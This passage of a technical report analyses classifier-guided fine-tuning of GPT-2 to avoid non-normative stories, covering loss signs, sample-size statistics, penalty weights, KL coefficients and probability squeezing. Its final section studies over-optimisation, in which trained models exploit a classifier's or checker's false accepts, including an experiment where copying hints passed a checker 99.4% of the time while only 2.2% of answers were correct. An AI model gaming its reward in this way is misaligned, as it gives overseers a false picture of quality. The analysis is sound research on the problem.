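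So the few lines of mathematics and description don't determine whether the researchers ran an update that reduces non-normative text, increases it or ignores the labels.

The code would show which update Peng and colleagues used, but the paper doesn't link to any. The conference's publication record for the paper lists none, and the first author's résumé, *Xiangyu Peng CV*, links only to the paper. Anyone reproducing the experiment will have to choose an update, and the signed loss is the safe choice. The earlier single-sentence check should use a rejected sentence here, because the printed loss would pass the check with an accepted sentence.

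### The same loss in a later project

The formula appeared again in *XFBoost* (2022), in which Peng and Sollami trained a model to write descriptions of clothes for online shops from a photograph and a product name. The model sometimes contradicted the photograph or made up details, such as a founder's name. Peng and Sollami collected human judgements of the descriptions, trained a yes-or-no reward model on them, and used the reward model's labels to fine-tune the generator.

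Their loss is the 2020 one without the decay factor, and they also add the loss to each logit. They require ρ to be at least 1, which would make sense if the intended formula had a minus sign before u. The model would then stop learning from rejected sentences at ρ = 1, and larger values would make those sentences less likely. Nothing special happens at ρ = 1 with a plus sign, though the choice of bound may be a coincidence.

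The paper's two definitions of the labels also conflict. Where the loss is presented, a label of 0 means that people did not prefer the description, but where the reward model's training is described, 0 means that they did. If the program used the second convention in the printed loss, the factor 1 − C(s) would be 1 for good descriptions, giving them the larger coefficient, and gradient descent would favour them as intended. The two reversals would have cancelled out, much as they did for the KL penalty in OpenAI's overnight accident. However, nothing indicates that the 2020 experiment had its labels reversed in this way.

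A third possibility is that the program measured the log-loss on the human-written description of each product in the fashion dataset. *XFBoost* defines L(s) using target words it describes as the "ground truth", which generated text doesn't have. Under this reading, the formula would make sense, because it would train the model harder on the human description whenever the model's own attempt was bad. But that would be weighted learning from examples, not a policy gradient.

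Peng and Sollami asked people whether each description was accurate, attractive and grammatical. Fine-tuning significantly increased the share rated accurate (p < 0.01), even though the reward model classified at most 83% of generated descriptions correctly. The shares rated attractive and grammatical stayed about the same.

Peng and Sollami had also tried another method, which raises the probability of words that match attributes detected in the photograph, such as "cotton", and lowers the probability of words that conflict with them. This method significantly improved the original generator's accuracy when used alone, but gave no statistically significant improvement when added to the fine-tuned model. They take this to mean that fine-tuning had already taught the model what the word-by-word adjustments would have added. If so, skipping the adjustments would save computation every time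 the model writes. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for their interpretation, since the comparison could easily have missed a small gain.

The success is some reason to think that the code behind the printed formula worked, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from a different model trained for a different task.

### What people found in the generated stories

Peng and colleagues had crowd workers label sentences from each adapted model before and after fine-tuning with the classifier. These labels are the best evidence about the 2020 experiment because training against an imperfect classifier could have taught GPT-2 to satisfy the classifier but not human readers.

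The percentages are consistent with quite small samples. For ROCstories, 58.49% is 31 sentences out of 53, and 22.64% is 12 out of 53. The *Plotto* figures match 35 out of 48 and 26 out of 49, and the science-fiction figures match 80 and 55 out of 301. These counts are enough to calculate a confidence interval for each drop. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of sentences, the 95% margin of error is approximately

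1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

For ROCstories, this is 17.4 percentage points on a drop of 35.8.

| Text | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Drop in percentage points, with 95% interval | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 58.49% | 22.64% | 35.8 (18.4 to 53.3) | 61% |
| *Plotto* | 72.91% | 53.06% | 19.9 (1.1 to 38.7) | 27% |
| Science fiction | 26.58% | 18.27% | 8.3 (1.7 to 14.9) | 31% |

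The abstract's claim of a 27–61% reduction covers these three results, but the evidence for them varies a lot in strength. The ROCstories drop is far too large to be due to chance in which sentences the workers saw. The science-fiction drop is much smaller, but it is also fairly convincing (p ≈ 0.015) because it is based on six times as many sentences.

The result for *Plotto* is borderline. The confidence interval for the drop only just excludes zero, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The true drop could be nearly 40 points or almost nothing. Narrowing the margin of error to five points would have required about 690 sentences from each model. With three workers per sentence, that is more than 4,000 judgements, which helps to explain why the tests were so small.

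The relative reductions are just as uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 33% to 78% for ROCstories and from about 7% to 49% for science fiction. The data therefore don't support ranking *Plotto* and science fiction by their reductions of 27% and 31%.

These intervals reflect only the choice of test sentences. Another training run, with different random draws, could have produced a better or worse model, and testing more sentences from a single model cannot measure that variation. The intervals are also calculated as if the sentences were independent. If fine-tuning made many of them nearly identical, the 53 sentences would contain less information than 53 independent ones.

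Even so, the share of non-normative text fell in all three cases, and in two of them the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. This is evidence that the program did not simply differentiate the printed loss, since that should have raised the share unless differences in length outweighed the labels. It is weaker evidence that training used the labels, because a general preference for short sentences could also have lowered the share. Sentence length alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of 36 points, but the drop of 8 points for science fiction is less conclusive.

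After fine-tuning, people still objected to more than half of the *Plotto* model's sentences and almost one in five of the science-fiction model's. *Plotto* is full of crime and betrayal, so a model adapted to it needs a lot of correction. But people also called 58% of the ROCstories model's sentences non-normative before fine-tuning, even though ROCstories is about everyday life. That model improved the most, but its text was initially much worse than its source material would suggest. Its improvement may therefore not be a good guide to what the method can do for a model that already produces mostly normative text.

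### Toxicity and sentiment

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 with their toxicity and sentiment classifiers. On data balanced between the two labels, the share of unwanted text fell, but the decreases were within the sampling error.

The sentiment percentages are consistent with samples of 97 sentences from each model. At that size, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 14 points when the percentages are near 50, so a real improvement of ten points would usually not be statistically significant. The balanced runs could therefore reflect either a useful effect or no effect, and they add little evidence that the method works with other classifiers.

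Classifier accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. The toxicity and sentiment classifiers agreed with people more often than the *Plotto* and science-fiction classifiers did. If accuracy were the main limit, the toxicity and sentiment runs should have gone better than the two weaker story runs.

### Fluency and variety

Perplexity stayed roughly steady when Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the story models for normativity. It rose in the two toxicity runs, from 54.8 to 62.3 (14%) and from 50.5 to 60.1 (19%). These increases correspond to about 0.13 and 0.17 in log-loss per word.

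A rise in perplexity usually means that fine-tuning has made the model worse at predicting ordinary language. Here, some of the rise could be a sign of success, because a model that has learned to avoid toxic comments should give them less probability, which raises its perplexity on any test text that contains them. Measuring perplexity separately on toxic and harmless comments would distinguish the two effects. General damage would raise it on both, while successful avoidance would raise it mostly on the toxic ones.

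The story models' steady perplexity suggests that they stayed fluent, but it doesn't measure how varied their stories were. Peng and colleagues reported no measure of diversity, such as the share of distinct phrases or the similarity between continuations of the same prompt. If the ROCstories model had answered every prompt with some version of "She went home", its human-approved rate would still have been very high.

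They also did not compare fine-tuning with filtering by the same classifier. By the earlier estimate, filtering the science-fiction model's output would leave about 7% non-normative text, or perhaps 4–11%. Fine-tuning left 18%, with a margin of error of about four points. These figures come from separate tests, but on this evidence filtering, the simpler method, would have removed more of the non-normative text without changing the model.

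## How strong the penalty should be

The penalty may have been too weak, which could explain why fine-tuning left more non-normative text than filtering would have. We can't check this because the October 2020 paper doesn't give the penalty strength ρ or compare different values of it. Later studies offer some guidance, but "strength" can refer to three settings: the weight on rejected sentences, the weight on accepted sentences, and the KL coefficient β.

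### What each setting changes

Let w⁺ be the weight on accepted sentences and w⁻ the weight on rejected ones. An accepted sentence then contributes w⁺ × ℓ(s) to the loss and a rejected one contributes −w⁻ × ℓ(s). The signed loss from the REINFORCE derivation is the case where w⁺ = 1 − b and w⁻ = b. If the samples are fresh and the program uses total log-loss, the average update is

(w⁺ + w⁻) × ∇J

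where J is the pass rate. On average, only the sum of the weights matters, and it acts like a learning rate. The split between them affects how noisy the updates are, and it has a larger effect when the program reuses old samples.

Developers can change the balance between rewards and penalties by multiplying the penalties by a constant or by moving the baseline. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes that these two methods are closely related when rewards are yes-or-no. Penalties twice as large as rewards correspond to a baseline of 0.67, and penalties five times as large correspond to 0.83.

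The KL coefficient, β, changes where training ends up. Without a KL penalty, the average update pushes the pass rate towards 100%. With one, training should settle where a further gain in pass rate no longer outweighs the extra divergence from the base model. Doubling both weights has the same effect on this end point as halving β.

### The decay factor in the GPT-2 experiment

The GPT-2 experiment multiplied ρ by a decay factor of 1 − 0.05i, where i is the training iteration number. According to the first version of the paper, *Fine-Tuning a Transformer-Based Language Model to Avoid Generating Non-Normative Text* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020), the factor shrinks the steps so that training doesn't overshoot a minimum. The factor reaches zero at iteration 20 and then turns negative, which reverses the penalty. The table shows the effect for ρ = 2, using total log-loss and the corrected formula,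 which has a minus sign before u.

| Iteration | Decay factor | Coefficient if accepted | Coefficient if rejected | Average update, as a multiple of ∇J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.25 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 25 | −0.25 | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

After iteration 10, the model starts to learn from rejected sentences, though less than from accepted ones. After iteration 20, it learns more from the rejected ones, and the pass rate falls. With the plus sign printed in the paper, the last column changes sign, so training would help only after iteration 20.

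Peng and colleagues may well have stopped before then. They report seven iterations for an early sentiment experiment, and the factor is still 0.65 at the seventh. They also describe the penalty as lying between 0 and 1, which rules out a negative factor and implies that ρ was about 1 or less, at least in that version.

A floor would remove the risk. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) doubled the weight on selected words at the start of training, lowered the multiplier by 0.005 per step until it reached 1 after 200 steps, and held it there. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 53.2% with the decay and 51.8% without it.

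### Why the push never finishes

Log-loss has no upper limit, so a program can always reduce −w⁻ × ℓ(s) further by making a rejected sentence less likely. *RIFT* (2026) proves that the gradient with respect to the sentence's probability grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. It warns that this can cause numerical overflow and destroy what the model learned from good examples.

The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because training adjusts logits, not probabilities. The push on a word's logit is proportional to one minus the word's probability, so it can't exceed a fixed size. But a word that the model has almost eliminated still gets nearly the full push every time it appears in a rejected sample.

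How much harm this does depends on whether the model trains on fresh or stored samples. As a bad sentence becomes less likely, a model training on fresh samples writes it less often, and so is penalized for it less often. A stored sentence is penalized every time the program reads it, however unlikely it has become. Suppose a bad word starts with a probability of 50%, only its own logit can change, and the learning rate is 0.1. After 1,000 average updates on fresh samples, its probability is about 1%. After 1,000 updates on a stored copy, it is about 10⁻⁴³.

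*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that training on stored bad samples drives the logits towards minus infinity and eventually makes the model degenerate. Stopping early, using a baseline or adding a KL penalty helps, but the paper argues that all three work by partly or fully ignoring the bad samples, which limits how much the model can learn from them.

The baseline matters more for stored samples than for fresh ones. Lowering b by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the coefficient of every text, accepted or rejected. This has no effect on average for fresh samples, but for stored ones, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains, it adds some ordinary language-model training on them, which keeps the model from moving too far from them.

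### Where the freed probability goes

Probabilities must add up to one, so other sentences gain whatever probability a rejected sentence loses. Suppose four words could follow "He", and the model samples the rare bad one. The table shows one update with the learning rate and penalty weight both set to 1.

| Word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| waved | 60% | +0.60 | 68.3% |
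| left | 30% | +0.30 | 25.3% |
| sang | 9% | +0.09 | 6.2% |
| stabbed | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The probability of "stabbed" falls by less than one percentage point, but that of "waved" rises by more than eight, nearly all of it from the two other harmless words. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) says it happens because the update raises every other word's logit in proportion to that word's current probability. It adds that the effect can spread to the model's responses to other prompts.

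*SPS* (2026) links squeezing to penalties on words that are already unlikely. If "stabbed" had started at 60% and the harmless words at 30%, 9% and 1%, the same update would have raised the probabilities of all three harmless words. Tang and colleagues saw both patterns in real models, where heavier penalties on likely words in wrong answers kept the output more varied and heavier penalties on unlikely words made it less varied.

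A natural remedy is to weaken the downward push on a rejected text once it is already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Squeezing is probably only part of the problem in DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) points out that the upward push on the preferred response counteracts squeezing, and argues that changes in how the model represents the prompt internally also matter.

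Penalties sometimes produce gibberish, seemingly when the penalised words are likely ones. Squeezing doesn't explain this, because it makes text more predictable. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on its wrong answers, and it ended up writing garbled characters. They think this training kept moving probability from likely words to all the others, including irrelevant ones.

Longer texts are more likely to contain junk. If each word has a 0.1% chance of being junk, about 2% of 20-word sentences contain some, compared with 63% of 1,000-word answers. A model that writes short sentences for stories can therefore probably tolerate a heavier penalty than one that writes long mathematical arguments.

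### Penalties that fade

The unlikelihood loss replaces the unbounded penalty with one that fades. For a bad word with probability p, the loss is −ln(1 − p), which falls to zero as p does. The two penalties push on the word's logit very differently:

| Probability of the bad word | Downward push with negative log-loss | Downward push with unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
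| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The loss −ln(1 − P(s)) is a poor match for a label on a whole sentence, because a typical sentence has such a tiny probability that the loss barely changes the model. Developers could apply it to each word of a rejected sentence instead, but it would then penalize the most predictable words most. In "He pushed the old man into the path of the bus", the word "of" might have a probability near 99% and would receive most of the penalty, while "into" might receive little. Negative log-loss penalizes the least predictable words most, which is why it preserves grammar.

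*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) didn't have this problem, because its token-level loss penalised a known set of words, those that had already appeared in the text. Even so, *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) found that the token-level loss could raise the probability of irrelevant words. According to the gradient in the 2019 paper, if the good word and the bad word have equal weight in the loss, this happens whenever the bad word's probability is above 50%.

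With only sentence labels, it seems more sensible to reduce the whole sentence's penalty once the sentence is much less likely than it was under the base model. PPO's clipping already does something similar within each batch, since a sample stops lowering a word's probability once it has fallen by about 20%.

### Learning mostly from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for heavy penalties. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, in batches of 1,024 with eight answers per problem. The right-only version trained only on right answers, with a raw reward of +1, and the wrong-only version trained only on wrong answers, with a raw reward of −1. Neither used a baseline or a KL penalty. A third version, weighted REINFORCE, used both kinds of answer but multiplied the reward for right ones by 0.1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one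 attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
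| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

On MATH, the largest of the three tests, right-only training falls behind the untrained model by the fourth attempt. The weighted version is a good compromise, but its lead over wrong-only training is small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is one problem.

The difference between wrong-only and right-only training was larger for a second model, Qwen3-4B. This model can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode turned off. Wrong-only training raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, almost as high as the 94.5% it gets with the mode on. Right-only training did not improve the score.

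Each wrong answer has ten times the weight of a right one, but the totals are closer than ten to one because right answers are more common. If 63% of answers are right, the wrong ones have a total weight of 0.37 and the right ones 0.063, a ratio of about six to one. At 90% right, the totals are 0.10 and 0.09. The penalties therefore dominate early on, when there is most to correct, and the totals even out as the model improves.

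Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of steps of wrong-only training, but not with the weighted version. A few right answers seem to be enough to prevent the decline.

Tang and colleagues tried right-only and wrong-only training on three models and got less encouraging results. On a mathematics model much like Zhu's, training on either kind of answer alone helped, but training on both worked better. On a model that had already learned to reason from another model's answers, training on either kind alone did harm. The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, produced garbled text when trained only on wrong answers, and learned to guess the result without working it out when trained only on right ones.

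They then varied the two weights on the mathematics model and found that doubling the penalties relative to the rewards gave the best validation results. The ratio mattered much more than the absolute size. We should expect this because they trained without a KL penalty and used the AdamW optimizer, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so doubling both weights makes little difference. A developer who raises ρ under such an optimizer is mostly changing the balance between accepted and rejected text.

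In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on open-ended medical questions, where an answer counted as good if it scored at least the average for its prompt. They kept one weight at 1 and varied the other from 0.05 to 5. When the weight on bad answers was 0.2 or less, the answers quickly became short and uniform. At a weight of 5, the reward was highest but fluctuated a lot late in training. They recommend penalties about five times as large as rewards.

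That recommendation is based on measures of similarity to a reference answer. Similarity of wording rose from 0.301 with equal weights to 0.335 or 0.337 with five-to-one weights, but equal weights scored 0.312 in another of the paper's tables, so part of the gain could be noise. The published comparison of ratios also omits scores from a language-model judge. On one dataset, the model trained only on good answers scored 0.783 with that judge, while the one trained only on bad answers scored 0.544. A developer who cares more about quality than similarity to a reference might well choose a lower ratio.

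They also propose adjusting the balance during training by multiplying the weight on good answers by the ratio of the model's current entropy to its starting entropy, within set limits. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. If the model's outputs become too similar to each other, entropy falls, which lowers the weight on good answers.

None of these studies used a classifier of norms or injuries. I would treat two to one as a reasonable ratio to try and five to one as the maximum.

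### Why penalties alone failed in another study

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They simplified training as far as they could, using one mathematics problem, one answer per step, and the raw reward without a baseline. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, small Llama and Qwen models learned to solve the training problem every time, in about 200 steps for Llama, and improved on other problems. With rewards of 0 for right and −1 for wrong, the reward stayed close to −1 and accuracy on other problems kept falling.

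Because there is no baseline, the version with rewards of 0 and 1 trains the model only on right answers, and the version with rewards of −1 and 0 trains it only on wrong ones. These versions correspond to b = 0 and b = 1, respectively, and have the same average update. The second is therefore close to the wrong-only training that worked for Zhu and colleagues.

The number of samples probably explains much of this. Each of Zhu's batches had 8,192 answers, so a lot of the noise cancelled out, whereas Hu and colleagues updated the model after every answer.

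The starting pass rate also affects how noisy training is. Wrong-only training updates the model on each wrong answer, and right-only training on each right one. If the individual updates are similar in size, the noise is roughly proportional to how often they happen. At a pass rate of 10%, about where Llama started on one of the problems, penalties alone are nine times as noisy as rewards alone, while at 63% they are less noisy.

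A model that learns only from penalties can also get stuck. Once nearly all its answers are wrong, penalties keep changing it at every step, but it has no right answers to move towards. Under the 0-and-1 rewards, the same model would stay unchanged until it got an answer right.

Zhu's models were also larger than Hu's (4 and 7 billion parameters, compared with 1 and 1.5 billion) and already strong at mathematics, so probability taken from a wrong answer had a good chance of going to a right one. Size can't be the only factor, since the larger Qwen3-8B-Base also failed when trained with only wrong answers. The KL penalty doesn't explain the conflict, because Hu's models had a small one (β = 0.001) and Zhu's successful run on wrong answers alone had none.

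No experiment here changes these factors one at a time. Hu and colleagues tried four answers per step, but only with the 0-and-1 rewards. The obvious next test would be to run the −1-and-0 version with many more answers per step.

This suggests that a reward classifier's penalties are safest when most text already passes and riskier on prompts where nearly everything fails. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a method, CoRPO, that makes penalties larger on those riskier prompts by setting a minimum baseline. If two samples in eight pass and the minimum is 0.5, each rejected sample gets −0.5 instead of −0.25. The minimum is meant to prevent failures from being rewarded, but that can't happen anyway with yes-or-no labels and an ordinary average baseline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which randomly drops surplus rejected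 samples until there are as many accepted samples as rejected ones.

### Choosing β from a target pass rate

The KL coefficient is easier to set, because with yes-or-no rewards there is an exact formula for it. Suppose an accepted text earns 1 and a rejected one 0, and training maximises the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best possible distribution multiplies the base model's probability for each accepted text by e^(1/β), leaves the rejected ones alone, and rescales everything to add up to one. The odds of acceptance therefore rise by a factor of e^(1/β). If A is the base model's pass rate and μ the new one,

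μ / (1 − μ) = e^(1/β) × A / (1 − A)

Taking logarithms gives the formula that Dymetman recommends for choosing β:

1/β = ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A) / A)

For a target pass rate of 90%, β is 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90% of the time, no reward is needed and β is infinite. Dymetman argues that developers should fix the target rather than β, since the same β gives different pass rates with different base models.

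The smallest KL divergence that can achieve the target is

κ = μ ln(μ / A) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ) / (1 − A))

which is the two-outcome calculation from the start of the report.

The ROCstories result is a useful example, although Peng and colleagues used no KL penalty. People accepted 41.5% of the model's sentences before fine-tuning and 77.4% after. A change of that size corresponds to a β of about 0.64 and requires a KL divergence of at least 0.27 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Strictly, the formula applies to the classifier's acceptance rate, which rose from 35.9% to 73.6%. Those figures give similar values, a β of 0.62 and at least 0.29 nats.

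Higher targets from the same 41.5% start would need the following:

| Target pass rate | β | Smallest KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 77.4% | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 99.9% | 0.14 | 0.87 |

A perfect filter would have a divergence of 0.88. The last few percentage points seem to add little divergence, but in practice they are hard to reach through training without losing variety, and a very small β makes this problem worse.

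By this formula, the β of 0.001 that Hu and colleagues used hardly limits the pass rate, since it would multiply the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the best distribution unchanged, so their two reward schemes had the same optimum. The failure must have come from the optimization process.

The formula assumes that the two rewards differ by 1 and that the divergence is the total for the whole text. If the rewards are +1 and −1, they differ by 2, so β has to double to give the same target. If the program averages the divergence over 20 words but leaves the reward as it is, β has to be 20 times larger.

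A target based on the average pass rate can leave the worst prompts with a low one. At β = 0.64, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of about 4.8 on every prompt. The pass rate for a calm scene would rise from 82% to 96%, but a fight scene that starts at 10% would only reach 35%.

If the penalty decays while the KL coefficient stays constant, the KL term gradually undoes the training. For example, if the reward gap were multiplied by 1 − 0.05i at iteration i, the ROCstories target would fall from 77% at the start to 61% at iteration 10 and back to 41.5% at iteration 20. Reducing the learning rate instead avoids this, because it makes the steps smaller without changing the target.

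### A procedure for setting the strength

1. Sample at least 500 texts from the base model and run the classifier on them to estimate A. At 41.5%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which puts the β for a 77.4% target between 0.57 and 0.71. Estimate A separately for difficult prompts.
2. Choose a target pass rate and calculate β and κ.
3. Start with the baseline equal to each prompt's average pass rate, so that accepted and rejected samples have the same total weight.
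4. Do short runs with the penalties multiplied by 1, 2 and perhaps 5, using fresh samples and the same β. Compare them on prompts that were not used in training, and have people label some of the output.
5. Keep the smallest multiplier that reaches the target. If a larger one helps early on, reduce it to 1 over the course of training and hold it there.

The pass rate, KL divergence, entropy and output length are worth tracking during training. Reading a few samples from every round also helps, since a person can easily spot garbled text that the classifier may not detect.

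| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate levels off below the target, and the KL divergence is low | β is too large, or the learning rate is too low | Check the reward gap and the KL units, then lower β or train for longer |
| The KL divergence is far above κ for the current pass rate | The model is changing in ways that the labels don't require | Stop earlier, or lower the learning rate |
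| Entropy falls quickly and the output gets shorter | The weight on accepted text is too high | Raise the baseline slightly |
| Entropy climbs, and odd words or characters appear | The penalties are too strong | Lower the multiplier, and fade penalties on text that is already rare |
| The reward swings widely late in training | The penalties are too strong, or the batches are too small | Reduce the multiplier over time, or use more samples per step |
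| Nearly every sample for a prompt fails, and this doesn't improve | The model has no accepted text to learn from | Drop surplus rejected samples, or add some acceptable examples |

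## Over-optimisation of the classifier

A fine-tuned model can reach its target pass rate without pleasing human readers, because the pass rate includes text that the classifier accepts by mistake. Over-optimisation occurs when the pass rate rises but human approval rises less, stays flat or, in bad cases, falls.

### Two models with the same reward

Suppose 70% of a base model's outputs are good, and the classifier accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 outputs, it accepts 63 good texts and 3 bad ones, so about 4.5% of the filtered texts are bad. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the base model is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42 nats.

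A model that writes only false accepts, the bad texts that the classifier passes, would also have a perfect pass rate. Its divergence from the base model would be at least −ln 0.03, about 3.5 nats. Both models receive a reward of 1 for every output, so the reward alone does not determine which one training approaches. That also depends on how far the model is allowed to move from the base model and on the path it takes.

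The gap between 0.42 and 3.5 makes a KL limit look safer than it is, because there are many models in between. If a share q of a model's outputs are false accepts and the rest are good texts that pass, its divergence is at least

q ln(q / 0.03) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.63)

| Share of bad text, with a perfect pass rate | Smallest KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|
| 4.5% (the filter) | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
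| 30% (as bad as the base model) | 0.76 |
| 50% | 1.29 |
| 100% | 3.51 |

More than doubling the share of bad text takes less than 0.03 extra nats. With a budget of 0.76 nats, a model could pass the classifier every time and still write as much bad text as it did before training.

Training with a KL penalty wouldn't produce such a model if it found the best solution. That solution raises the probability of every accepted text by the same factor, so false accepts would stay at 3 in every 66 accepted texts, and the human-approved rate would rise from 70% towards 95.5%. With a yes-or-no reward, over-optimisation comes from the steps training takes towards that solution.

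As in the four-sentence example, the accepted texts that are already common get the biggest pushes. Suppose the false accepts, which make up 3% of the model's output, are all one stock reply, while the good and rejected texts are spread over thousands of sentences, each with a probability of 0.01%. If every text has its own logit, the stock reply gets 300 times the push of any good sentence. The pass rate then rises almost entirely because the model gives the stock reply more often, and with enough training it would write nothing else.

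Real models share weights between texts, so exploitation can also spread by resemblance. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens for a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. For each group of texts, let g be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, and let q be the share of false accepts among accepted texts. Under exact gradient training, q grows when

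(g_false − g_good) · (g_good − g_rejected) + q × |g_false − g_good|² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour good texts over rejected ones also favour false accepts over good ones. This might happen if the classifier associates politeness with good behaviour and therefore accepts polite threats, and those threats are the politest texts. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so exploitation tends to reinforce itself.

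In the simulations, the outcome depended on how common false accepts were at the start. When 10% of accepted outputs were initially false accepts, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, a failure that the reward curve would not have shown. The experiment made copying easy to learn, since they had first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints.

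### The gap between the classifier and people in the GPT-2 experiment

Peng and colleagues reported both the classifier's labels and people's, so we can look for over-optimisation in their results. Fine-tuning the science-fiction model reduced the share of its sentences that the classifier labelled non-normative from 35.11% to 15.79%, and the share that people labelled non-normative from 26.58% to 18.27%. The classifier labelled more sentences non-normative than people did before fine-tuning, and fewer afterwards.

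By the estimate used earlier for filtering, the classifier originally rejected about 82% of the bad sentences and 18% of the good ones. If those rates had stayed the same, it should have rejected about 30% of the new sentences:

0.183 × 0.82 + 0.817 × 0.18 ≈ 0.30

The classifier rejected about 16%, a gap of 14 percentage points. Like the earlier estimate, this comparison treats the separate tests as samples from one population. If each figure comes from about 300 independent sentences, the margin of error on the gap is roughly seven points. The human percentages fit a sample of 301 sentences and the classifier's don't, so the humans and the classifier may have judged different sets. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the classifier's error rates on the model's output probably changed.

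That sounds like exploitation, but training that works perfectly would change them too. Any method that makes accepted text more common leaves fewer false rejects among the good sentences and more false accepts among the bad ones. A fairer comparison is with an ideal model that has the same rejection rate after training and hasn't changed the mix within the accepted or the rejected text. About 7% of the accepted science-fiction sentences were bad originally, and about 62% of the rejected ones. At a rejection rate of 15.79%, the ideal model's output would be

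0.842 × 7.2% + 0.158 × 62.4% ≈ 15.9%

bad by human standards. People found 18.3%. The excess of 2.4 points is well within its margin of error, which is about 5.5 points. The same calculation for the other two story collections gives this:

| Text | Classifier's rejection rate if its error rates had not changed | Actual rejection rate | Bad text expected from ideal training | Bad text that people found |
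|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 30% | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 59% | 61% | 53% |
| ROCstories | 36% | 26% | 27% | 23% |

In all three cases the classifier rejected less text than its old error rates would predict, but only the science-fiction model did worse than ideal training when judged by people, and only slightly. One of the sentiment runs started from a model trained only on negative reviews, and its improvement was larger by human ratings (34 points) than by the classifier's (26 points). So the experiment gives no good evidence that GPT-2 exploited the classifier, though it can't rule out a small effect, and longer training might have produced a larger one.

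### How human approval rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring quality throughout optimisation with human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

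The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly exploitation erodes it (this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient). In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

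Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so knowing a safe KL budget for one method is little help in choosing one for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the small reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

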